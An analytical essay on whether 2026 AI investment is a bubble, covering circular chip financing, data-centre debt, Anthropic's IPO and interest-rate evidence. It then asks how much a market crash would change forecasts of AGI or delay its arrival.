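Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, and the AI company spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, but no outside customer has paid anything yet. Critics call this circular financing. It can be sensible, as when carmakers lend money to car buyers. But if the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

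Nvidia is at the center of many such arrangements. *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026), a Fortune commentary, reports that Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio data center campus built for OpenAI, an Nvidia customer. Chipmakers also often guarantee the resale value of chips used as loan collateral, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's report. A fall in demand could therefore cost chipmakers far more than their balance sheets suggest.

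#### Zitron's case

Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter about AI companies' finances, argues in *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (2026) that the whole build-out now depends on whether OpenAI and Anthropic can pay their bills. He adds the $3 trillion in the Federal Reserve's report to Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments and the more than $718 billion that OpenAI owes Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle in future payments. The total is just over $4.6 trillion. He says outsiders don't know when most of it is due or how much of it the companies could cancel.

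Zitron's total counts some data centers twice. If Anthropic promises to pay Google for computing power and Google promises to rent a building to supply it, the total includes both promises, although Anthropic's payments are meant to cover Google's rent. But Zitron is right that the promises form a chain. If Anthropic stopped paying, Google would still owe the rent.

Zitron's figures for Microsoft are more worrying. In the fiscal year to June 2026, Microsoft had about $34 billion of AI revenue, $24.1 billion of it from OpenAI, and about $115 billion of capital spending, mostly for AI. Zitron compares the two directly, which is unfair because the equipment will earn money for several years. On the five-year assumptions above, $115 billion of spending requires $69 billion of revenue a year, about twice what Microsoft earned from AI. Some of the equipment hadn't started earning yet, but the revenue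 also has to pay for equipment from earlier years.

Zitron also estimates that OpenAI accounted for about $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the latest quarter. OpenAI's own revenue that quarter was about $10 billion. If both figures are right, OpenAI paid Microsoft about as much as it received from customers, and had to cover its other costs with money from investors. This is the best example of why it is hard to tell how much of the demand for data centers would exist without outside financing.

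Zitron sells a $70-a-year premium newsletter about "the finances of the AI bubble", so he has a commercial interest in there being a bubble. That is a reason to check his interpretations more than his documents. The Financial Times independently verified the OpenAI accounts he published in June. He is partly right to dispute that AI revenue growth is "accelerating dramatically". Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter even in dollar terms, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. But its revenue was still twelve times that of a year earlier, and his argument should give that more weight.

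#### CoreWeave

CoreWeave borrows money to buy GPUs and rents them to AI companies. In October, the yield on its bonds due in 2031 rose above 16%, and Minevich cites Reuters for a nearly 63% chance that it defaults within five years, or about 18% a year. If that figure comes from market prices, as such figures usually do, it includes the extra return investors demand for bearing the risk, so the real chance is probably lower. Still, lenders were this worried even though Nvidia had agreed to buy any unsold CoreWeave capacity until 2032.

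High borrowing costs can ruin a project that would otherwise make money. On the five-year assumptions, a builder that pays 10% for capital needs 60 cents of yearly revenue for each dollar spent, while one that pays 16% needs 72 cents. Amazon or Microsoft could make money on a data center that would bankrupt CoreWeave, even with the same chips and customers. CoreWeave's bonds are therefore strong evidence of fragile borrowing, but they don't establish that there are too many data centers.

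### What the central banks are worried about

According to 樊, the Federal Reserve's November report estimates new debt for advanced computing at more than $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This kind of borrowing rose from less than 6% of new bonds from financially strong nonfinancial companies in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. Morgan Stanley's forecast for all of 2026, quoted by Minevich, is lower, at nearly $570 billion, presumably because the bank counts fewer kinds of debt. Morgan Stanley was a lead underwriter of Anthropic's share sale and earns fees from such deals.

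Banks would bear some of the losses. EconoTimes reports that the largest US bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data center developers, utilities and others involved in financing AI computing. That doesn't mean they could lose $1 trillion, because a loan to Microsoft is much safer than one to a new developer with a single customer.

The European Central Bank's (ECB) *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that current share prices depend on very ambitious earnings expectations for AI-related firms, and that circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to gauge. Institutions like the ECB don't make money from being right about a bubble, but they have a reason to warn too often, since people blame them for crises they missed.

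*美联储金融稳定报告预警AI相关风险* (赵, 2026), a Chinese news report, says 87% of the people the Federal Reserve surveyed named AI as a risk to financial stability over the next 12 to 18 months, up from 50% in May. Some respondents meant AI-driven cyberattacks, and others meant high share prices or complicated loans, so the 87% figure does not show near-unanimous belief in a bubble.

The Federal Reserve's report also contains some reassuring evidence. Government bond yields had risen significantly, but the extra return investors demand for holding financially strong companies' bonds instead had changed little, so the alarm about CoreWeave hadn't spread to those companies. Expected earnings had risen faster than share prices over the past year, so the ratio of prices to expected earnings had fallen, though this is reassuring only if companies achieve those earnings.

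Many people compare the build-out with the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than they could sell. The internet survived, as Minevich says, but many of the companies that paid for it failed. The Federal Reserve thinks AI investment may soon outpace that boom. One difference it notes is that, at least until this year, cash from their existing businesses has reduced how much the largest cloud companies needed to borrow.

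That advantage is shrinking. The Next Web reports that the build-out has pushed free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, below zero at Alphabet and Meta. Both companies are still profitable and could return to positive cash flow by building less. A company like CoreWeave can't easily do the same, because it must keep paying lenders for the chips it already owns.

### Signs of a shortage

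*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic used $5 billion of computing power under short-term commitments in the third quarter, and that this cost significantly more than comparable computing power under its multi-year contracts. If there were already too many data centers, the company could have bought short-term capacity cheaply, just as travelers can get a cheaper last-minute room when a hotel is mostly empty.

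This is good evidence about the autumn of 2026 but much weaker evidence about 2028, when many of the data centers now under construction will be open. Minevich expects a wave of distressed and underused projects between 2028 and 2031, and this year's prices don't rule that out.

Revenue from each unit of computing power has also risen quickly. Tully reports that Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar of computing costs in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 two quarters later. In his August interview, Dylan Patel described a similar change at OpenAI, which he says once lost money each time it ran GPT-4 on older Nvidia chips. The newest models earn much more than the cost of their computing power.

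Patel's company, SemiAnalysis, sells research on the chip industry, so it benefits from interest in the boom. He also said people believed OpenAI could start to make a profit in the third quarter, but it went on to lose more than $10.9 billion that quarter. His claim may be right about the cost of answering customers' requests, but OpenAI also has to pay for research, training and staff.

Businesses are also buying more. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over twelve months, up from 950 a year before. Rijo also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Circular financing alone is unlikely to explain these numbers, because suppliers such as Google and Nvidia can't account for thousands of separate customers. Nolan notes that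 price cuts and contract discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which may be an early sign of competition, but that was small compared with its $5.4 billion in revenue growth.

The suppliers are also making real profits, unlike many telecom companies in the 1990s. Minevich, who expects heavy losses among speculative builders, agrees that Nvidia remains highly profitable. Nvidia's shares nevertheless lost over 30% of their value, nearly $2 trillion, in the six weeks after October 6. Some of that fall may be unrelated to demand for AI, since its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November and Congress has called him to testify.

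### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the price was above the range the company had given and valued it at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares for roughly $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Anthropic (2026) then announced that the banks running the sale had bought the 147 million extra shares they had an option to buy, which brought the total to about $93.5 billion. A private sale at the same time raised the total to more than $100 billion.

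Anthropic's shares rose as much as 34% on the first day and closed at just over $97, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Two days later they were at about $85. Dina reports that by December 2 the company was worth $1.4 trillion, a little less than at the offer price.

Believers can point out that investors paid more than the expected price in a week when worries about AI had pushed American share indexes to a seven-month low. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said demand for AI shares far exceeds supply, though he plans to sell shares in his own company next year. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is already profitable and has spent very little, because it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. He wrote this before the filing included a third-quarter operating loss.

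Doubters see the same sale as a way for early investors to cash out. *Heads they win. Tails you lose* (Blakeley, 2026) calls it a textbook example of how bubbles move wealth upward before they burst, leaving people who bought at the peak with the losses. Grace Blakeley concedes that most new shares jump and then fall back, so two days of trading are poor evidence for her view. Both she and Mowshowitz publish on Substack and have an incentive to attract subscribers.

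New Constructs, which sells investment research, called Anthropic's offering the "most ridiculous IPO of 2026" and said it doesn't think the company has a viable business. *Anthropic's record $81.3 billion IPO triggers public doubts over safety* (Ma, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the firm's main reasons were operating losses and competition from open-source models. The competition is a serious threat to prices. The objection about losses is weak because Anthropic would have made an operating profit in the third quarter without the donation charge, and the business produced cash in the first half.

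A rough calculation suggests how much growth buyers are counting on. Suppose a mature Anthropic keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit and investors value it at 25 times that profit. To be worth $1.4 trillion today, it would need $224 billion of revenue a year, 3.3 times its third-quarter pace. If getting there takes five years and investors want a 10% annual return, it would need about $360 billion, or 5.3 times that pace. Such growth isn't absurd for a company whose revenue grew twelvefold in the past year, but shareholders are exposed if cheaper models pull prices down.

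OpenAI's valuation is harder to defend than Anthropic's. It is seeking new money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 31 times its third-quarter revenue pace, compared with about 21 times for Anthropic. It is also losing far more money. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that their valuations shouldn't be within 20% of each other.

Anthropic's share sale also made its borrowing less of a concern, even if the buyers overpaid. Unlike lenders, shareholders can't demand their money back when the price falls. With more than $100 billion of new money from shareholders, Anthropic can pay its computing bills for longer if revenue disappoints. OpenAI doesn't have that protection yet. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes loans expensive, and it has had to give investors more time to join a $20 billion funding round, which is less than half the cash it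 expects to burn this year.

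## Would a bubble be evidence that AGI is far off?

A bubble would be some evidence against near AGI (by about 2030), but weaker evidence than many skeptics suppose. AGI could plausibly be near or distant whether or not there is a bubble.

The usual skeptical story combines a bubble with distant AGI. In it, models remain useful but unreliable at open-ended work, customers never spend enough to pay for the data centers, and the companies that borrowed most go bankrupt. In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, David Cahn connects the two by arguing that AGI is the only goal that can explain the scale of debt-funded spending by companies such as Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave. If he is right and AGI is far off, those companies have badly overspent.

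A bubble could also burst shortly before AGI arrives. In *The Two AIs*, Brown calls a bust in 2027 followed by AGI by 2030 "logically consistent", because investors can change their minds overnight while data, hardware and research advance at a slower, physical pace. For example, lenders could lose patience in 2027 and several data center owners could fail. Their chips would still work, so a richer company could buy the chips cheaply and its researchers could reach AGI three years later.

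If there is no bubble and AGI is near, AI takes over more and more paid work, and computing power stays so scarce that even old chips rent for good prices.

The investment could also pay off even if AGI is still far away. At this year's pace of spending, the four largest builders would eventually need about $2.2 trillion in yearly revenue, roughly 2% of world economic output. AI could plausibly earn that as a very good tool. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the economist Basil Halperin similarly thinks AI could bring a surge in growth like that of the late 1990s and make AI companies a lot of money, without an economic explosion in the next five years.

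### Would near AGI make the investment pay?

Some skeptics argue that a bubble would show that language models aren't a quick path to AGI, because if they were, the companies building them would soon be hugely profitable and there would be no bubble. The logic is valid, but it assumes that the people who fund AGI will receive the profits from it.

Competition may pass most of the gains to customers instead. Suppose an AI can do a job that pays $80,000 a year, using $2,000 of computing. A company with no rivals might charge $70,000 for it. If five companies have equally good AI, they will undercut one another, and the price might end up near $3,000. Customers then save $77,000 per job. An investor who built a data center expecting $20,000 per job loses money, even though the AI works as well as the investor hoped.

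In *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?*, Tyler Cowen (2023) thinks owners of capital don't capture most of the gains from fundamental innovations, and gives Gutenberg as an example. So far, customers have paid a lot for the best models, and Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year. Customers would have less reason to pay extra if several companies reached AGI within a few months of each other.

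Revenue can also arrive after the loans fall due. For example, a company might borrow $10 billion for three years at 10% to build a data center that will last five. After running costs, the data center earns $1.5 billion a year for three years, then $6 billion a year for two years, once much better models arrive. That is enough to repay the money with 10% interest over the five years. But when the loan falls due after three years, the company owes $10 billion and, after paying interest, has saved only $1.5 billion. If nobody will lend to it again, it goes bankrupt, and whoever buys the data center for $5 billion collects $12 billion over the next two years. By the definition used here, this isn't a bubble, because later earnings justify the investment, but it would be hard to tell it from one in the year of the bankruptcy.

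Finally, investors may be right about the technology but back the wrong firms. Internet search became one of the most profitable businesses in history, but people who bought shares in 1999 in Excite, then a leading search site, lost nearly everything. Google didn't sell shares to the public until 2004.

### When better methods make chips less valuable

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers calls the build-out reasonable given how much people use AI, but precarious. If research and software improve models more than scaling does, he writes, hardware becomes "a liability and not an asset". His examples are Moonshot AI and Z.ai, small Chinese companies that he thinks matched the best models with few resources. Such companies could also run their models on Huawei's chips, which would lower the value of data centers full of Nvidia chips.

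Dettmers also thinks the largest AI companies could lose their cost advantage in running models. Large models cost less per answer when they serve many users, so a small firm running an open model (one whose weights anyone can download and use) pays more per answer than a large company does. He expects better software to let small firms run a 300-billion-weight model as efficiently as OpenAI or Anthropic runs its own.

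A year later, chip owners don't seem to have suffered much from any of this. Anthropic was still paying extra for short-term computing power in the third quarter of 2026. Whether better methods hurt chip owners depends on how many more tasks customers order when AI gets cheaper. Suppose a new method cuts the compute for each task to a sixth. If customers then order nine times as many tasks, the work takes 50% more computing power, and chip owners benefit. If customers order only three times as many, half of the chips sit idle.

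The same new method would let researchers do six times as much with the chips they have. Fast algorithmic progress could therefore bring AGI nearer and still ruin data center owners. This makes the first of Dettmers's threats hard for a skeptic to use, since the software that devalues the hardware is also a reason to expect AGI sooner. The danger to owners is probably greatest before AGI arrives, because a chip that could do a skilled worker's job would be worth far more than today's rent, unless there were more chips than useful work for them.

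### How much should a crash change a forecast?

People often can't identify a bubble until years later, but they can see a crash. Suppose a crash means that AI shares lose half their value within two years. A forecaster gives near AGI a 30% chance, and thinks a crash is 30% likely if AGI is near and 50% likely if it isn't. (These numbers are invented.)

Out of 100 possible futures, 30 have near AGI, and 9 of those have a crash. Of the other 70, 35 have a crash. If a crash happens, 44 futures remain, and AGI is near in 9 of them, so the forecaster should lower the 30% to about 20%. If there is no crash, 56 futures remain, and AGI is near in 21 of them, so the forecast should rise to 37.5%. Anyone who would lower their forecast after a crash has to raise it, at least a little, if the two years pass without one.

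The size of the change depends on the ratio between the probability of a crash if AGI is near and the probability if it isn't. If these are 45% and 50%, a crash lowers the forecast only from 30% to 28%. If they are 10% and 60%, the forecast falls to 7%. A crash could even raise the forecast, for example if governments restrict AI companies out of fear that AGI is close. If a crash is 50% likely when AGI is near and 40% likely when it isn't, the forecast rises to 35%.

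The forecaster will usually know something about why the crash happened, and that knowledge matters more than the crash itself. The next table splits the original 30% and 50% among four causes, again with invented numbers.

| Cause of the crash | Chance if AGI is near | Chance if it isn't | Forecast for near AGI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates or politics | 10% | 10% | 30% |
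| Weak demand from customers | 9% | 20% | 16% |
| Models stop improving | 2% | 15% | 5% |
| Better methods leave chips idle | 9% | 5% | 44% |
| Cause unknown | 30% | 50% | 20% |

A crash caused by stalled models would be the most informative kind, because a stall directly contradicts what short timelines predict. But forecasters could learn most of this from tests of the models, without looking at share prices. A crash caused by weak demand is harder to interpret. Demand may be weak because AI can't do the work, or because hospitals and law firms are slow to change, and their slowness is little evidence about what a laboratory can build. Higher interest rates can bankrupt a heavily indebted company however capable its models are.

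AI shares had a smaller fall in the autumn of 2026. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) describes a sell-off after the US midterm elections in which investors worried about tighter permits and regulations for data centers. Nvidia's shares also fell sharply. But in November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who relied on share prices alone would have lengthened their timelines that autumn, even though the models' results were good reasons to shorten them.

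A crash could still reveal information that outsiders lack. If investors who had seen a company's unreleased models refused to give it more money, that would be stronger evidence that AGI is far off than a general fall in share prices would be.

### What do interest rates imply?

Bond prices also reflect what investors expect, and most people who buy government bonds aren't betting on AI companies. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates (rates after subtracting expected inflation) would be much higher if investors expected transformative AI, which they define as AI that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction.

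Someone who expects to be ten times richer in ten years has little reason to save now. Someone who expects to be dead has little reason to save either. In both cases people save less, and borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract the savings that remain. Economists often write the growth part as

r = ρ + γ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, 2% growth gives an interest rate of 3%, and 30% growth gives 31%.

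Few investors would be certain of 30% growth, and a chance of it affects yields much less than certainty would. Consider a bond that pays $100 in T years. If everyone is dead or extremely rich by then, the $100 is worth almost nothing to its owner. A probability p of such a future therefore lowers the bond's price by at most the fraction p, which raises its yearly yield by at most −ln(1 − p)/T.

| Chance of transformative AI before the bond pays | Most it adds to a 10-year real yield | Most it adds to a 30-year real yield |
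|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 30% | 3.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

On December 3, 2026, inflation-protected US government bonds yielded 2.93% over 10 years and 3.31% over 30, according to the Chinese financial news service Yicai. The 10-year real rate was 1.6% when Chow and colleagues made their argument in a forum post in early 2023. Even if expectations of transformative AI caused the whole rise since then, the rise would imply only about a 12% chance of transformative AI within ten years by this formula. The 30-year real yield was also higher in January 2000, when few investors were thinking about AGI. Commodities Chart's *US 30-Year Treasury Real Interest Rates* (2026) gives a peak of 4.39% that month.

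Chow and colleagues argued that interest rates are low either because transformative AI is unlikely for decades or because markets radically underestimate it. AGI could also arrive without 30% economic growth if organizations adopt it slowly. Halperin calls the interest-rate argument a "simple gut check" that suggests explosive growth is unlikely soon, and says it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5% growth. So low rates are better evidence against a sudden economic transformation than against AGI itself.

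The evidence that growth raises real rates is also limited. Chow and colleagues found that higher long-term real rates were associated with faster growth later in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada. But the data start in 1985 at the earliest, the observations overlap, and none of these countries has grown at close to 30% a year. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI were expected to invent treatments that add decades of healthy life, for instance, people might save more now to afford them.

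### Why have real yields risen?

About two thirds of the rise in the 10-year real yield since early 2023 came after May 2026, when the yield averaged 2.04%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). Anyone who attributes this to investors starting to expect AGI has to rule out several more ordinary causes.

Inflation is one of them. *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher* (Phillips, 2026) links a September sell-off to renewed fear of inflation and a very strong economic report. But on December 3, ordinary 10-year bonds yielded 5.07%, only 2.1 percentage points more than inflation-protected ones, so investors didn't seem to expect high inflation for long. A strong economy could still raise real yields if investors expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates.

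Heavy borrowing is a better explanation. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. The US government was on course to borrow about $1.9 trillion this year. Investors want a higher return to buy so many bonds. AI borrowing can therefore raise real yields even if lenders expect only interest payments from an ordinary, profitable company.

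Brooks blames government debt for the rise in long-term yields and uses the November sell-off as a test. He argues that if AI borrowing had pushed yields up, they should have fallen when investors became worried about the build-out, but they hardly moved. This is only weak evidence against the AI explanation, because a bad week for shares doesn't cancel the bonds that companies have sold or still plan to sell.

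Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied a longer period. They estimated the real interest rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed, which has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up its changes in the three days around each important piece of news. News about government budgets explained about 20% of the rise. Around AI news, the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. They call the rise a puzzle. Their data end in 2025, before this year's jump.

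*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) also found that yields fall when AI improves, based on 30 releases of major models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner.

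The simple theory predicts the opposite. Investors may have lowered their expectations of growth, or come to think an extreme outcome less likely. But Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which investors expect AI to raise growth. The gains may go mainly to wealthy people who save most of their income, or AI may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They also cite the economist Dan Björkegren's finding that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of open ones. That fits the explanation about wealthy savers quite well, since anyone can use an open model and its owner captures less of the gain.

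Given these results, small changes in yields are a poor guide to what investors think about AGI. The results do less to weaken the argument based on the level of yields. A 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years could raise the 10-year yield by as much as seven percentage points, and effects of a few tenths of a point would be unlikely to hide most of that increase.

### Are high share prices evidence for near AGI?

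High share prices, which believers sometimes point to instead, are only somewhat more likely if AGI is near than if it isn't. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it went public. To justify that price, on the rough assumptions used earlier, Anthropic would need about five times its current revenue within five years, which it could reach without AGI by selling very good software.

Chow and colleagues consider share prices a more ambiguous signal than interest rates. Faster growth should raise profits, but it should also raise interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today. Fear of extinction lowers share prices too. Fear of a smaller disaster might raise them, because a worker who expects to lose a job to AI could buy AI shares as insurance.

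Companies' spending may be a better guide to what their managers expect. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with their spending. They infer high expectations of economic growth, with a lot of uncertainty, from that spending and industry forecasts. But the inference holds only if the companies are spending sensibly, which people who see a bubble deny.

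Rises and falls in share prices should be judged by the same standard. A skeptic who would treat a crash as strong evidence against AGI arriving soon should have counted the record demand for Anthropic's shares as evidence for it. Likewise, believers shouldn't make much of the brief jump in Anthropic's shares on their first day of trading if they blame Nvidia's fall on politics.

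## How much would a crash delay AGI?

A crash could change when AGI arrives, as well as when people expect it, because AI research depends on money that investors and lenders can withhold. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a reply to the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that Wall Street expects a different future from the scenario's, and that this will have an important influence on events.

The Nasdaq, a technology-heavy share index, fell 10% in one week this November, its steepest weekly fall since 2020, according to Croucher's *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (2026). AI shares had partly recovered by December 1, as Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reports, but they fell again three days later. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months and was nearly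 20% below the company's target for the quarter.

A fall in share prices slows research only if it makes raising money so expensive that companies cancel data centers. Researchers then get fewer chips for training and experiments, and fewer people enter the field. How much this affects a company depends mostly on where it gets its money.

### Who would have to cut back

A lower share price alone wouldn't stop OpenAI's research. The company expects to spend $40 billion more than it takes in next year. At the $1.25 trillion valuation it is seeking, it could cover that by selling about 3% of the company. At half that valuation, it would have to sell about 6%, which its owners would dislike. OpenAI would be in danger if investors stopped buying its shares altogether.

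Companies that rely on loans get into trouble sooner. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record on November 5 (The Korea Times, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). Higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller firms to raise money (Ya Libnan, *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears*, 2026). *Data-center listings pulled and bonds dumped as AI stocks sell off*, by the investment blogger Mark (2026), reports that the data center companies AirTrunk and Firmus and the energy developer SB Energy paused or dropped plans to sell shares in October. Nvidia has helped finance many of its customers, but now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about doing so.

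The link between share prices and AI spending is weakest for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, because their customers keep paying them even when share prices fall. But the link is stronger than it used to be. Most of the big American cloud companies have spent more this year than their operations bring in, so they need lenders too. Their managers could also cut spending to please shareholders. Richard Saperstein, an investment manager quoted by Croucher, thinks a slowdown would free up cash and make the boom last longer.

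An AI company with paying customers could keep doing research even if investors stopped funding it. Anthropic is bringing in revenue at a rate of $68 billion a year, and a megawatt of computing costs $10 million to $15 million a year. Half of that revenue would pay for roughly 2.3 to 3.4 gigawatts, or two to three sites the size of Colossus 2. That is plenty for research but much less than Anthropic has promised to buy, so the company would have to renegotiate its contracts or default on them.

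Final training runs account for a small part of AI companies' spending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing for a leading run costs about $500 million and projects that the next generation will cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic's share sale raised enough to pay for at least ten runs at $10 billion each. Experiments and customers use far more computing power than final runs, and expanding the supply of computing power costs hundreds of billions of dollars. The report warns that companies may sharply reduce this investment if revenue disappoints, and that progress would then depend more on algorithms.

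### Todd's couple of years

In May 2024, *AI stocks could crash* (Todd, 2024) pointed out that Nvidia's shares had fallen by more than half in both 2018 and 2022, and that option prices implied about a 15% chance of another such fall within a year. Benjamin Todd, who had about half of his own share investments in AI companies, thought this could happen while models kept improving. A sell-off might start merely because AI revenue failed to double in a year.

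Todd wrote that a 50% fall in AI shares could maybe lengthen his timeline for transformative AI by "a couple of years". That figure probably covers more than the delay a crash would cause. He gives two reasons for the longer timeline: companies would have less capital, and a crash might show that investors expect AI to spread more slowly. Only the loss of capital would cause a delay, so his estimate of the delay alone is presumably shorter.

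Much of the essay is about how a crash would affect people who work on AI safety. Their funding would shrink, because many of their donors own AI shares, and at the same time the public would start to see them as alarmists who had fallen for a bubble. New AI laws would also be harder to pass for some years. If so, a crash would make a deliberate slowdown of AI less likely, which could cancel out part of the delay.

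A reader replied that a burst bubble would hurt AI much more than the dot-com crash hurt the internet. The reader argued that AI progress comes from exponential growth in compute and algorithms, which depends on exponential growth in investment and in the number of researchers. Apple, by contrast, held over $250 billion of cash in 2017 because it had no good way to invest it, so taking money away from Apple would hardly have affected the iPhone.

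Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot, but said much of the growth in compute is already "baked in" because companies order chips and start buildings long before they use them. A cut today might take a couple of years to affect research, and new advances might have attracted fresh money by then. The reader found this persuasive. Todd also conceded that borrowing pays for more of the compute now than when he wrote the essay, so a crash in share prices is more likely to come with a fall in investment.

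### Two estimates of the delay

A commenter on the forum LessWrong guesses that a burst bubble could leave AI models in 2031 with as little as a third of the compute they would otherwise have. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a threefold shortfall would put it 1.2 years behind (ln 3 / ln 2.5). AGI would be delayed that long only if methods also fell 1.2 years behind. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of methods) would grow 15-fold a year and make up the shortfall in about five months.

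Now suppose that compute stops growing for two years and then resumes its old growth rate. Without the freeze, effective compute would have grown 225-fold (15 × 15). If methods keep improving sixfold a year, effective compute grows 36-fold instead. The shortfall is a factor of 6.25, or about eight months of normal growth. If methods stop improving as well, the delay is the full two years.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, because researchers need compute to find better methods. After two years of frozen compute, experiments have 6.25 times less compute than they would have had. In Tadepalli's model, where experimental compute has an exponent of 0.45, methods then improve 56% more slowly. Over the two years, researchers make about 16 months' worth of normal progress.

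*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) gives labor more weight, with an exponent of 0.8, which would leave 0.2 for compute. The table shows the delay at the end of a two-year freeze under these and more extreme assumptions. In the middle three rows, research labor grows as it would have without the freeze.

| How much better methods depend on compute | Gain from methods in two years | Delay |
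|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 36-fold | 8 months |
| A little (exponent 0.2) | 20-fold | 11 months |
| Nearly as much as on labor (0.45) | 11-fold | 13 months |
| Entirely (exponent 1) | 5-fold | 17 months |
| Methods stop improving | None | 24 months |

If progress in methods depends entirely on compute, the delay keeps growing after the freeze, approaching the full two years, because experiments still have less compute than they would have had without it. Whitfill and Wu's two models differ on whether labor can replace compute, and they correspond to opposite ends of the table.

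The labor assumption may be too generous. A crash would discourage some people from entering the field, and the AI agents that could replace them need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for running models as a possible bottleneck, separate from compute for experiments. A freeze in the number of chips would therefore also limit the number of AI agents, although better methods would let each chip run more of them.

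#### If growth never recovers

Both estimates assume that compute eventually grows as fast as before. A lasting slowdown would cause a much longer delay. In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* calculated that halving every model's time horizon once would delay AI that can do month-long tasks by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. Fewer doublings remain now, so the same slowdown would cause a shorter delay. If the horizon is 12 hours and doubles every four months, AI would be able to do month-long tasks in about 15 months, and a doubling time of eight months would add another 15.

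Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a rule that if the growth rate of research compute halves, the growth rate of time horizons halves too. They apply it to OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028, and project that AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are greater for longer and more reliable horizons because more of the growth toward them happens after the slowdown begins.

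To test part of the model, they looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same methods but differ in training compute. Time horizons rose fairly steadily with compute over about four orders of magnitude, with some leveling off at the highest compute levels. If the leveling is real, a slowdown would cause a longer delay than they estimate.

However, the rule assumes that compute is the only input to better methods, which rules out a software-only singularity from the start. Adding human researchers as an input meant that halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, but that calculation left out AI that does research. METR's later findings at Anthropic suggest that such AI already speeds up progress considerably. A four-year delay therefore looks like a reasonable upper estimate if you think AI can't speed up research much,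 and too long otherwise.

Some slowdown may also come without a crash. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will build in smaller steps and check the returns before paying for the next one. Larger projects also take longer to complete. A forecaster who already expects this slowdown shouldn't count it again as part of the delay from a crash.

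### What earlier busts left behind

In Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko says the British railway mania of the 1840s was the largest technology bubble in history, measured by real investment relative to the size of the economy. Railway shares lost about two thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. Over the same years the network grew from roughly 2,400 miles to about 6,000 because companies finished many of the lines they had begun, a large-scale example of the baked-in growth Todd describes. Passengers and freight used nearly all the new lines, and Odlyzko says revenue covered the running costs even though investors did terribly.

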